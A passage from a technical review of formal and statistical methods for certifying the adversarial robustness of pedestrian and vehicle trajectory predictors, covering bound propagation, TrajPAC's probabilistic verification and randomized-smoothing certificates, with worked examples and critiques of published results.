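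The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two ideas. It computes bounds, divides the input region into smaller parts, and discards the parts it has settled (Li, Zhong and colleagues, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). It returns "true", "false" or "unknown" within a time limit (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026).

### Why trajectory predictors are hard to verify

Recurrent networks process a track one position at a time and feed each result into the next step. Lin and Hong explain that any looseness in the bounds passes through the same loop and can accumulate. If each step widened the bounds by half, they would be about 26 times as wide after eight steps. Lin and Hong reduce this looseness by splitting the units that matter most, starting with the earliest time steps. They mention trajectory prediction as a use for recurrent networks but tested only image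 and pen-stroke classifiers.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers such as AgentFormer, combine information from different road users using weights that also depend on the input. The weights always add up to one, but bounding each weight separately discards this constraint. Suppose two neighbours are both exactly 10 m ahead and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Their weighted average must be 10 m, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 6 m to 14 m. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is among the latest papers on tighter methods.

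Random sampling also complicates verification, because the same track can produce different predicted paths. A verifier could fix the random numbers, but the proof would then cover only that draw. It could instead treat them as extra inputs, but normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a statement about every possible output may be false even without an attack. For a diffusion model, the verifier would also have to carry the bounds through every denoising step.

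### Networks designed for verification

Certified training tightens bounds by including them in the training loss. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, for a classifier, training raises the lower bound on the correct class's score above the upper bounds for the other classes. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) notes that interval and similar bounds widen far too much from layer to layer, so networks need robust training to compensate.

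A trajectory predictor could instead be trained to minimise the largest possible distance between its bounded output and the true path. If it predicts several futures, the designer would again have to choose which to bound. The predictor could also get narrow bounds by ignoring its input, the failure that Cao and colleagues tried to avoid in RobustTraj.

A Lipschitz-bounded network is designed so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a known value $\gamma$. An L2 change of 0.1 m in the track can therefore move the output by at most $0.1\gamma$ m. For a simple ReLU network, multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a valid $\gamma$. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) notes that limiting each layer separately gives conservative bounds, and that newer designs are less conservative.

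However, prediction needs some sensitivity. Suppose a predictor assumes that a pedestrian keeps the velocity implied by her last two positions. Twelve steps ahead, it predicts $x_2+12(x_2-x_1)=13x_2-12x_1$, which has a Lipschitz constant of about 17.7. Shifting the two positions by 3 cm in opposite directions moves the predicted endpoint by 75 cm. Estimating her velocity from the first and last of eight positions would reduce the constant to about 3.2, but the predictor would respond more slowly when she stops or speeds up.

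As of October 2026, there appears to be no published deterministic certificate for a modern road-user trajectory predictor, nor any certificate that uses certified training or a Lipschitz-bounded network. Among the closest recent work, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) concerns a network that steers the vehicle itself, not a trajectory predictor. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) tests predictors on ETH/UCY and nuScenes, but guarantees only that their output sets contain the true future with a chosen probability. That guarantee requires new scenes to be statistically interchangeable with the calibration scenes, and an attacker can violate this requirement by altering the tracks.

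Networks that are easy to verify are also rare in autonomous driving as a whole. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) concludes that designing them is still an open problem.

### Two definitions of robustness for random outputs

TrajPAC, presented in 2023 by Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the 2022 attack on vehicle predictors), can verify large predictors because it provides a weaker guarantee. It treats the predictor as a black box and gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that, with high confidence, a statement holds for all but a small fraction of cases.

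They define two properties for a predictor whose output is random. Both allow every coordinate of the pedestrian's track and of her $N$ neighbours' tracks to change by up to $r$.

- Label robustness: every path that the predictor can output for any altered scene has an ADE of at most $s$ from the true future.
- Pure robustness: every such path has an ADE of at most $s$ from at least one path that the predictor can output for the original scene.

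Suppose $s$ is 1 m and a pedestrian crosses the road. Given any permitted track, a predictor outputs the same two futures, a crossing path 0.2 m from the truth and a waiting path 3 m from it. The predictor is purely robust because its outputs never change, but it is not label-robust because the waiting path is more than $s$ from the truth.

Suppose another predictor outputs two crossing paths on the original track, 0.7 m and 0.9 m to the left of the true path. Under attack, it outputs only one path, 0.8 m to the right. This predictor is label-robust because every path stays within 1 m of the true one, but it is not purely robust because the new path is 1.5 m from the nearest original path.

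Pure robustness has a serious gap because it allows an attack to remove some of a predictor's original outputs. If an attack removed the first predictor's crossing path and left only the waiting path, the predictor would still count as purely robust, because the waiting path was among its original outputs. But the vehicle would no longer expect the pedestrian to cross.

The experiments use best-of-20 versions of both properties. For label robustness, only the closest of 20 sampled paths has to be within $s$ of the truth, so the first predictor could pass. This makes the test practical for multi-modal predictors but hides changes in probability. If an attack reduced the chance that each sample is a crossing path from 0.9 to 0.5, only about one in a million sets of 20 samples would contain no crossing path.

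The best-of-20 definition of pure robustness is also lenient, but the proof describes a stricter test that draws one original path at random and compares it with 20 paths from the altered scene. If the experiments follow the proof, they would usually detect an attack that stopped the predictor from producing a path it had often predicted.

### Bounding the error from samples

TrajPAC verifies one scene at a time.

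1. Draw $K$ altered scenes uniformly from the permitted box, run the predictor on each, and record the distance $d_i$ from the true or original path.
2. Fit a linear function $\tilde\Delta(X)=X\cdot\alpha+\beta$ to these distances. Linear programming finds the coefficients that give the smallest margin $\lambda$ for which
$$|\tilde\Delta(X_i)-d_i|\le\lambda\quad\text{for all } i=1,\dots,K.$$
3. Compute the largest value of the linear function in the box and add the margin:
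$$\tilde\Delta(\hat X)+r\sum_j|\alpha_j|+\lambda,$$
where $\hat X$ is the original scene.
4. Compare this bound with $s$.

If the fitted distance at the original scene were 0.40 m, the absolute coefficients added up to 10, and the margin were 0.15 m, then a radius of 0.03 m would give a bound of 0.40 + 10 × 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.85 m. This is below 1 m, so TrajPAC would return "yes". If the bound exceeds $s$, TrajPAC searches for a real violation among the samples and at the point where the linear function is largest. It returns "no" if it finds one and "unknown" otherwise.

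The number of samples must satisfy

$$K\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\eta+2T(N+1)+1\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of past steps. With confidence at least $1-\eta$, the margin then holds for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. The term $2T(N+1)+1$ counts the coefficients of the linear function, one per coordinate plus the constant. For $\epsilon=0.01$, $\eta=0.001$, eight past steps and three neighbours,

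$$K\ge 200\,(6.91+64+1)\approx 14{,}400.$$

Raising the confidence by reducing $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only about 460 samples. Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the total, and 20 neighbours would raise it to about 68,800.

To save samples, Zhang and colleagues split the fitting into two phases. The first identifies the coordinates with the largest coefficients, and the second refits only those coefficients using new samples. This keeps the guarantee valid. For MID, the slow diffusion model, they used only 3,000 samples in the second phase, so their formula allows at most nine refitted coefficients.

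### Results for four pedestrian predictors

Zhang and colleagues tested three people from each of the five ETH/UCY scenes. They used a radius of 3 cm, thresholds of 1 m for label robustness and 0.5 m for pure robustness, and $\epsilon=\eta=0.01$. Each result below gives the number of "yes", "no" and "unknown" verdicts out of 15. The sampling times are calculated from the reported speeds and sample counts.

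| Predictor | Clean best-of-20 ADE (m) | Label robustness | Pure robustness | Sampling time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 | 8 / 4 / 3 | 8 / 1 / 6 | About 14 min |
| MemoNet | 0.40 | 11 / 2 / 2 | 14 / 0 / 1 | 5–9 h |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 | 1 / 13 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 43–57 min |
| MID | 0.30 | 5 / 8 / 2 | 13 / 1 / 1 | 14–15 h |

MemoNet did best on both properties. AgentFormer had almost the same clean error as MemoNet but was label-robust for only one person, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness here. Fifteen people are too few to rank the models precisely.

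MID had the lowest clean error and 13 "yes" verdicts for pure robustness, but only five for label robustness. Random sampling may partly explain this, because some of the thousands of sets of 20 paths may miss the true future by more than 1 m even without an attack. Running TrajPAC with a radius of zero would show how many "no" verdicts come from chance alone, but the smallest radius tested was 3 cm.

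Zhang and colleagues report a running time of seconds, but this covers only fitting the linear function and checking the bound. Sampling takes much longer, so TrajPAC can test a predictor in advance but could not check each prediction as the vehicle drives.

The size of the coefficients shows which positions matter most. In one scene that Zhang and colleagues examined, recent positions tended to matter more than older ones, and the pedestrian's own track often mattered most.

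The positive results also hold only for very small changes. For one person in the Zara1 scene, the label bound for MemoNet rose from 0.98 m at a radius of 3 cm to 1.12 m at 5 cm and 1.49 m at 10 cm. At 10 cm, neither MemoNet nor Trajectron++ had a bound below the threshold for either property. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, with changes of up to 2 pixels and a threshold of 50 pixels, PGD broke both properties of Trajectron++ for all three people tested.

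### What an attacker can do with the remaining 1%

The fraction $\epsilon$ is measured over scenes drawn uniformly from the box and over the predictor's own randomness. If random measurement errors follow that distribution, $\epsilon=0.01$ allows one violation per 100 predictions, or one every ten seconds for a vehicle that predicts ten times a second. An attacker, however, will search for violations. A "yes" from TrajPAC does not rule them out, and Zhang and colleagues do not look for them after a "yes", because finding one would not contradict the guarantee.

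Their method uses a linear function to extend the pattern in the samples to the corners of the box, where strong attacks often lie. This matters greatly in a scene with 64 coordinates. If all the coefficients were equal, random shifts would mostly cancel out, and even the worst of 14,400 samples would typically reach less than a third of the increase possible at the worst corner, leaving the linear function to supply the rest.

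Extrapolation works well if the error rises steadily. But suppose the error stays low until the shifts are halfway to that corner, then jumps because the predictor stops predicting that the pedestrian will cross. The samples would almost never reach the jump, so the fitted function would be nearly flat, and TrajPAC could return "yes" for a scene in which an attacker can make the predictor fail.

To check TrajPAC's results empirically, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD against Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. PGD found no counterexample in any case where TrajPAC had returned "yes". It also found none in the "unknown" cases, which suggests the bounds are usually cautious.

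This is some reassurance, but the check covers only 23 of the 66 "yes" verdicts, because Zhang and colleagues did not run PGD against MemoNet or MID. PGD also seems to have been a weak attack. TrajPAC found 21 counterexamples for Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, and PGD succeeded in only six of those cases. An attack that misses most known counterexamples can't provide strong evidence that there are none elsewhere, though Zhang and colleagues count this result in TrajPAC's favour. Some of the 15 counterexamples PGD missed may have come from an unlucky set of sampled paths, which PGD could not reliably reproduce. An attack that averaged its gradient over many samples would be a better test.

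Randomized smoothing can give a guarantee that covers the whole box, but only for a modified predictor. It is the basis of the certificates from Bahari and colleagues and of TrajRS, a later method from several of the researchers behind TrajPAC.

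## How does randomized smoothing put certified bounds around a predicted path?

Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee from adding noise to the past track, which produces a cloud of noisy copies around it. If an attacker shifts the track by much less than the width of that cloud, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so a majority vote or a median over the predictions can't change much. This is true however complicated the base model is, so smoothing also works for networks that are too large for a verifier to handle.

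### From a majority vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the basic result for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and returns the class that the base classifier outputs most often. Suppose there are two classes, class A wins a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies, and an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$.

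To find the worst possible outcome, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that loses the most votes for A. Its boundary between the classes is a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$, and the attacker pushes the input away from A's side. For this classifier, A's share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. No classifier with the same $p$ can do worse. Class A keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, so the certified radius is $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If A wins 90% of the copies and $\sigma$ is 0.2 m, $R$ is about 0.26 m.

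The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, whose outputs may even be random, so the result also applies to predictors that sample future paths. A larger radius cannot be certified from $p$ alone, because the flat-plane classifier's output changes just beyond this one.

### Bounding the mean

A predicted path consists of coordinates, so there are no classes to vote for. The simplest way to combine noisy predictions is to take the mean of each coordinate. If a coordinate always lies between $l$ and $u$, its mean can be rescaled to a number between 0 and 1 and treated like a vote share. For a chosen radius $R$, the smoothed output $\tilde f$ then satisfies

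$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(z-\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\;\tilde f(X+r)\;\le\; l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(z+\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

for every change $r$ with an L2 size below $R$, where $z=\Phi^{-1}\big((\tilde f(X)-l)/(u-l)\big)$.

If $R=0.1$ m and $\sigma=0.2$ m, then $R/\sigma=0.5$. For a coordinate that ranges from −10 m to 10 m and has a mean of 0, $z=0$. Since $\Phi(0.5)$ is 0.69, the upper bound is $-10+20\times0.69$, or about 3.8 m, and the lower bound is −3.8 m.

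The bound is this wide because the formula uses only the mean and the range, so it has to cover even a predictor that returns −10 m for half the noisy copies and 10 m for the other half. Pedestrian predictors don't behave like this, but if one did, an attacker could move 19% of its outputs from one extreme to the other and shift the mean by 3.8 m.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) met the same problem in *Detection as Regression* when they certified the boxes that detectors draw around objects in images. They point out that the width of the bounds also depends on where the mean lies in its range. If the mean in the example were 8 m instead of 0, the bounds would be 5.7 m and 9.3 m, less than half as far apart, even with equally scattered noisy outputs.

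### Bounding the median

Chiang and colleagues use the median instead, and their proof turns the problem back into a vote. Let $y$ be the 69th percentile of a coordinate's noisy outputs. Each noisy copy votes on whether its output is at most $y$, and 69% vote yes. With $R/\sigma=0.5$, the vote-share formula shows that an attacker can lower this share to $\Phi(0.5-0.5)$, which is exactly one half. At least half the outputs on the attacked track are therefore still at or below $y$, so their median is too. The same argument from the other side gives the 31st percentile as the lower bound. In general,

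$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\;\le\; q_{0.5}(X+r)\;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X),$$

where $q_p(X)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy outputs fall.

The median's bound does not require limits on the output, and it is narrow whenever the noisy outputs are close together. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the bound is 0.25 m either side of the median, compared with 3.8 m for the mean. The median is also less sensitive to outliers. If five of 100 predictions were 10 m and the rest were close to 0, the five would shift the mean by half a metre but barely change the median.

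Both bounds depend on $\sigma$. These are their values for $R=0.1$ m, with the mean bound again calculated for a coordinate centred at 0 in a range of ±10 m.

| Noise $\sigma$ (m) | Median bound (percentiles of the noisy outputs) | Mean bound (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 11th to 89th | ±7.9 |
| 0.2 | 31st to 69th | ±3.8 |
| 0.4 | 40th to 60th | ±2.0 |

More noise brings the percentiles closer together, but it also spreads out the model's outputs. For a linear predictor, the two effects cancel exactly. The constant-velocity predictor described earlier, which computes $13x_2-12x_1$, has a median bound of ±1.8 m at every noise level, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 m can move its output that far. Extra noise therefore tightens the bound only if the spread of the outputs grows more slowly than the noise.

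The median also has a weakness, because it treats each coordinate separately. Suppose three noisy runs predict the endpoints (0, 6), (−2, 10) and (−4, 8). The coordinate-wise median is (−2, 8), which none of the runs predicted. The bounds on the two coordinates also form a rectangle, and an attacker may be unable to move the endpoint as far as its corners. For the constant-velocity predictor, the corners are 2.5 m from the centre, but no permitted change moves the endpoint by more than 1.8 m.

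More recent theory suggests that the mean itself is not to blame for the wide bounds. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the output range with the variance $C$ of the noisy outputs and prove that the mean can shift by at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1}.$$

At $R/\sigma=0.5$, the bound on the mean is 0.53 standard deviations, or 0.27 m in the example, which is almost as tight as the median bound. A tighter version uses the gradient of the smoothed output, which measures how quickly the mean changes near the observed track. If that gradient is zero, the bound falls to 0.18 standard deviations.

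Zhang and Frank's bounds could make the mean competitive for trajectories, though a few extreme predictions would inflate the variance. They tested the method only on a single-output task, estimating the rotation angle of handwritten digits.

### A smoothed pedestrian predictor

Bahari and colleagues applied both kinds of smoothing to pedestrian path prediction. They used Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines the ETH, UCY and WildTrack recordings of people in crowded places. Each predictor receives 9 past positions and predicts the next 12.

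1. Make 100 copies of the past track and add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser, which removes part of the noise.
3. Run the base model on each cleaned copy.
4. Take the mean or median of each of the 24 future coordinates.
5. Compute a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate, which gives a rectangle around each of the 12 predicted positions.

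They fixed $R$ at 0.1 m and varied $\sigma$ from 0.08 m to 0.4 m. Because $R$ limits the L2 norm of the change to the whole past track, an attacker who moves all nine positions equally can shift each by at most 3.3 cm.

The mean formula needs a range for each output coordinate, but a trajectory predictor's outputs have no natural limits. Bahari and colleagues set limits through adaptive clamping. They run the predictor on the whole training set and record the smallest and largest value of each future coordinate. A new track could still produce a prediction outside that range, so during use they replace any value beyond a limit with that limit, which guarantees that every output stays within the range.

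Clamping has two drawbacks. If a person runs faster than anyone in the training predictions, the clamped predictor will underestimate how far she goes. The most extreme prediction in the training set also determines the width of the bound for everyone, since doubling the clamping range doubles that width if the mean stays at the same relative position in the range. In the experiments, median smoothing gave considerably smaller bounds than mean smoothing, so Bahari and colleagues used the median for the rest of their results.

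### Removing the noise that the defence adds

A predictor trained on clean tracks may perform badly on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training their base classifier on noisy images. Bahari and colleagues instead left the predictor unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it.

The denoiser is a small diffusion model. During training, it receives recorded tracks with various amounts of added noise and learns to predict that noise. In use, it starts from the diffusion step whose noise level matches $\sigma$ and removes the noise step by step. It is unconditional, meaning it learns what pedestrian tracks generally look like without information about the particular scene.

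This resembles the diffusion purification of attacked inputs, but purification relies on the diffusion model to remove an attack of unknown form. Here the model only has to remove noise of a known size that the defence itself added. The smoothing theorem treats the denoiser and the predictor together as one base model and assumes nothing about either, so a poor denoiser widens the bounds but does not invalidate them.

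Bahari and colleagues compared the noise left in the track, in metres, after several methods of cleaning.

| Noise added | Left by diffusion denoiser | Left by Wiener filter | Left by moving average | Left by fourth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The diffusion model is the best of the four, but only by up to 2 cm over the Wiener filter, a classical statistical method.

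The final bound half-diameter (FBD), half the diagonal of the last rectangle, measures the effect on the certificate. A denoiser lets the designer add more noise for the same loss of accuracy, so the fair comparison is at equal FDE.

| FDE (m) | FBD without denoiser (m) | FBD with denoiser (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The denoiser shrinks the rectangle by 29% to 35%. Much of this gain might be possible without a diffusion model, given how close the Wiener filter comes in the first comparison, but the published results don't include that test.

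The denoiser also helped in a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd. Noise of size 0.2 in the observed tracks raised the robot's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and the denoiser lowered it to 15.1%. The experiment tested only ordinary noise, without an attack or a certificate.

### Certified errors

Bahari and colleagues define the certified FDE as the distance from the true endpoint to the farthest point of the final rectangle. If the bounds are valid, no permitted change to the track can produce a larger error. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which the predicted path hits a neighbour's recorded path. The certified collision rate is the share in which at least one neighbour is inside the bounds.

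The table gives the results for median smoothing. EqMotion, AutoBot and D-Pool are learned predictors, while Social-Force uses hand-written rules. All of them predict a single future here. (For predictors with several futures, Bahari and colleagues certify each mode separately.)

| Predictor | FDE, original → smoothed (m) | Certified FDE (m) | Collision rate, original → smoothed | Certified collision rate |
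|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 → 1.26 | 2.27 | 7.4% → 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 → 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.4% → 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 → 1.17 | 2.05 | 8.8% → 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 → 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.1% → 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy on clean inputs only slightly. Error rises by 2 cm for EqMotion and by 9 cm for D-Pool, the largest increase. The certified errors are much larger, at 1.6 to 1.8 times the smoothed FDE.

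EqMotion has the lowest ordinary FDE and D-Pool has the lowest certified FDE, so Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust. This is plausible, but a difference of 7 cm is weak evidence for it. D-Pool gave up more accuracy than EqMotion, and a designer could make the same trade with EqMotion by adding noise. At an FDE of 1.2 m, EqMotion's FBD is 0.78 m, so its certified FDE should also be close to 2 m. Comparing the predictors at equal accuracy gives better evidence, because D-Pool has smaller bounds than the others as long as its FDE is below 1.25 m.

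The certified collision rates are a problem for a planner, because a robot that treated every certified rectangle as occupied would find a conflict with another person in about half of the scenes. In a similar single-future test, EqMotion's FBD was 0.99 m. If the final rectangle were square, it would measure about 1.4 m on each side, and in a dense crowd somebody is often standing in an area that size. The rates don't mean that an attacker could make the predictor forecast a collision in half of all scenes, because part of the rectangle may be out of the attacker's reach.

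When the noise and the permitted changes apply to everyone in the scene instead of one pedestrian, the FBD rises from 0.99 m to 1.21 m at the same FDE. If the 0.1 m limit then covers all the tracks together, as it does in the theorem, an attacker who altered ten tracks equally could change each whole track by only about 3 cm.

Although smoothing adds 100 runs, it only increases EqMotion's time per trajectory from 0.07 to 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, because the card processes the noisy copies in parallel. Total computation still grows about a hundredfold, so the delay could be longer on a vehicle's computer that is busy with other tasks.

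### Attacks on the original model

In their supplement, Bahari and colleagues ran PGD against the original EqMotion on part of Trajnet++, with the same L2 limit of 0.1 m. The attack raised the model's FDE from 1.12 m to 1.73 m. The certified FDE of smoothed EqMotion on these scenes was 1.87 m.

A total change of 10 cm can add 0.6 m to the error of an undefended predictor. The figures don't show that smoothing reduces this harm, because the attack was on the original predictor and the certificate covers the smoothed one. The smoothed predictor's error under attack could be anything up to the certified limit of 1.87 m, which is higher than the original's attacked error of 1.73 m. A stronger attack could also push the original's error above 1.73 m.

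Attacking the smoothed predictor with PGD would help show how loose the certified bounds are. Bahari and colleagues illustrate scenes in which such an attack left the smoothed prediction inside its certified rectangles, including one where the original model's prediction moved by more than 2 m. But they give no average error for the smoothed model under attack. Smoothing bounds can be very loose. Chiang and colleagues could certify an average precision of only about 4% for their object detector, yet an attack reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%. Schumann and colleagues later measured the errors of smoothed vehicle predictors under attack, but without certificates.

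### Is the bound guaranteed?

The median formula uses the exact percentiles of the noisy outputs. Nobody can compute these for a neural network, so they have to be estimated from a finite number of runs, and an unlucky set of runs can give bounds that are too narrow.

Earlier work allows for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues use a small number of samples to predict the class and typically 100,000 more to certify it. They replace the observed vote share with a lower value that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Chiang and colleagues run the model on 2,000 noisy copies of the input, sort the outputs, and choose bounds far enough out that each holds with 99.999% confidence. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes such confidence intervals as a standard part of the method. Zhang and colleagues also use one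 in TrajRS, with 10,000 samples.

Bahari and colleagues state no confidence level, and their algorithm computes the bounds directly from the median formula, without a correction. Unless their released code adds one, the bounds at $\sigma=0.2$ m are the estimated 31st and 69th percentiles of 100 outputs.

Such an estimate is too narrow about half the time. Each path has 48 bounds, two for each coordinate, so at least one is almost certain to be too narrow. If the outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 cm, the true bound is 25 cm from the median and the estimate is typically off by 6 or 7 cm.

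The correction used by Chiang and colleagues would fix this, but it would also widen the bounds. The next table shows the widths needed for 99.9% confidence per bound with 100 samples, assuming normally distributed outputs. Widths are in standard deviations of those outputs.

| $\sigma$ (m) | Exact bound | Corrected choice from 100 sorted outputs | Typical corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | ±1.25 | 2nd and 99th | ±2.06 |
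| 0.2 | ±0.50 | 17th and 84th | ±0.96 |
| 0.4 | ±0.25 | 25th and 76th | ±0.68 |

The correction makes the bounds 1.6 to 2.7 times as wide, with the largest increase at high noise levels. If EqMotion's results come from a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m or less, its certified FDE would rise from 2.07 m to between 2.6 m and 3 m. Even with the correction, the probability that at least one of the 48 bounds fails could be as high as 4.8%.

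The vehicle's own prediction adds another error because it is also a median of only 100 runs. The theorem bounds the exact median on the attacked track, so the sampled median could lie slightly outside even a perfect bound, typically by a few centimetres in the example above.

Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC because it is "probabilistic" and so doesn't guarantee robustness. By that standard, their own certificate isn't guaranteed either. A corrected version would still be probabilistic, but considerably stronger than TrajPAC's. TrajPAC allows violations in a small fraction of altered tracks, and an attacker can search for those tracks. A corrected smoothing certificate would cover every track within the radius and fail only if the defence drew unlucky noise, which the attacker can't choose. Without the correction, the published rectangles are best read as estimates of a guaranteed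 region.

The guarantee also covers only noise whose total size stays below $R$, although Bahari and colleagues promise bounds "under any input noise distribution" in their conference slides. Random errors of just 2.4 cm per coordinate add up to about 0.1 m over nine positions, so the guarantee may often not cover tracks from a real detector.

On the road, the vehicle has only the observed track, which someone may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the true track is within 0.1 m of the observed one, the rectangles around the current prediction also contain the smoothed prediction for the true track. They do not necessarily contain the pedestrian's actual future position. EqMotion's average endpoint error is more than 1.1 m, which is larger than its average FBD, so the true endpoint probably often lies outside the final rectangle.

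More samples would fix most of the statistical problem. At $\sigma=0.2$ m, the corrected bound shrinks from ±0.96 standard deviations with 100 samples to ±0.63 with 1,000 and ±0.54 with 10,000, close to the exact ±0.50. But 10,000 runs per prediction would take a hundred times as much computation as the published set-up, and running them in parallel on a graphics card could hardly offset the extra time.

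## Can a certificate cover every future a predictor proposes?

The certified rectangles described so far surround a single predicted path. A car that reaches the end of a road at a T-junction could turn left or right, and smoothing can distort both predicted paths.

Suppose the base model returns only its most likely path. A left turn ends at (−8, 12) and a right turn at (8, 12), where the first coordinate is metres to the right and the second is metres forward. Given 100 noisy copies of the car's track, the model predicts the left turn for 55 and the right turn for 45. The mean endpoint is (−0.8, 12), which is almost straight ahead, where there is no road. The median endpoint is (−8, 12), the end of the left turn. Chiang and colleagues count this as an advantage of the median, which selects one of two distinct outputs instead of averaging them.

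The advantage disappears when there are three options and the defence takes the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose that at a crossroads 40 of the 100 runs predict a left turn, 40 predict a right turn and 20 predict going straight on to (0, 20). The sideways median is 0 and the forward median is 12, so the smoothed path ends in the middle of the junction at (0, 12), which none of the runs predicted.

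Even where the median gives a sensible path, the bound around it can be too wide to be useful. With a radius of 0.1 m and noise of 0.2 m, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles. At the T-junction these are −8 m and 8 m, so the certified rectangle is 16 m wide. It has to be this wide because, in the worst case, an attacker could cut the share of left turns from 55% to 35% and flip the median to the right. The bound can be narrow around the left turn only if more than 69% of the copies produce that turn.

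### Matching the futures across noisy copies

The natural remedy is to smooth each mode separately, combining left turns only with left turns. This works if the predictor lists its futures in the same order whatever the noise, for example with the left turn always first.

A predictor that samples its futures has no such order. Its first future is a left turn in one noisy copy and a right turn in the next, so every place in the list has the same distribution and therefore the same median. At the crossroads, taking medians would turn 20 varied futures into 20 nearly identical paths that all end in the middle of the junction. Reusing the same random numbers for every copy would help, because each place in the list would then always come from the same draw. But the same draw may still decode into a left turn for one copy and a right turn for another.

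Chiang and colleagues faced this problem with object detectors, which return a list of boxes in no particular order. In one of their examples, two noisy images produce the same three boxes in different orders. Comparing the lists directly matches none of the boxes, sorting them by location first matches one, and dividing them into bins before sorting matches all three. A trajectory defence could divide futures into left, straight and right bins. A future that appears in only some noisy copies would then affect only its own bin.

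Chiang and colleagues fill an empty place in a bin with an infinite value. If the left-turn bin were empty in more than 31% of the copies, the upper bound would be infinite and the left turn would have no certificate. That is the right result, because an attacker might be able to remove this future.

Like a poor denoiser, a poor match widens the median bound without invalidating it. It also makes the smoothed path less sensible.

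### Certifying twenty modes and reporting one

Bahari and colleagues treat the predictor's $k$ modes as one long output with $k \times 24$ coordinates, so median smoothing gives every mode its own rectangles. They then report the mode with the lowest certified FDE. (Their 2024 draft instead kept only the future closest to the truth from each noisy copy and combined those.)

They tested this on EqMotion with $k = 20$, using pedestrian tracks from Trajnet++ and the same L2 radius of 0.1 m as before.

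| Smoothed EqMotion | FDE (m) | FBD (m) | Certified FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One future | 1.13 | 0.99 | 2.07 |
| Best of 20 futures | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.38 |

If the bounds are valid, the result guarantees a maximum best-of-20 error. The reported mode stays in the list under attack, so the closest of the 20 futures can't have a larger FDE than the one certified for that mode. The guarantee doesn't cover the probability the predictor gives to that mode.

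Bahari and colleagues attribute the smaller rectangles to each mode concentrating on a specific behaviour. But the gap between ordinary and certified FDE, which is how much error the certificate still allows an attacker to add, is 0.94 m with one future and 0.99 m with 20. Certified FDE therefore improves because the predictor makes more guesses, not because it is more stable.

The figures also contain a hint that the modes mix. No point of a rectangle can be farther from the truth than the distance from the truth to the rectangle's centre plus half the diagonal. With a certified FDE of 1.38 m and an FBD of 0.64 m, the centre must be at least 0.74 m from the truth on average. The predicted endpoint is only 0.39 m from the truth, so it must lie at least 0.35 m from the centre of its own rectangle. The noisy outputs are therefore lopsided, as they would be if a minority of copies sent the mode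 somewhere else. (If the FDE and the certified FDE came from different modes, that would also explain the numbers, but Bahari and colleagues state that they compute all the metrics for the selected mode.)

### Does each mode keep its meaning?

The method relies on each mode capturing a specific behaviour, which Bahari and colleagues present as fact. This is plausible for a predictor with fixed outputs, each trained to specialise, but not for one that draws new samples on every run.

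EqMotion's symmetry makes the assumption doubtful even with fixed outputs. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2023) prove in *EqMotion* that if the observed scene is shifted, rotated or mirrored, the prediction shifts, rotates or mirrors with it. If a pedestrian is alone and has walked in a perfectly straight line, mirroring her track about that line changes nothing, so the predicted path must be its own mirror image and therefore lie on the line too. The model can't predict a turn until her track bends.

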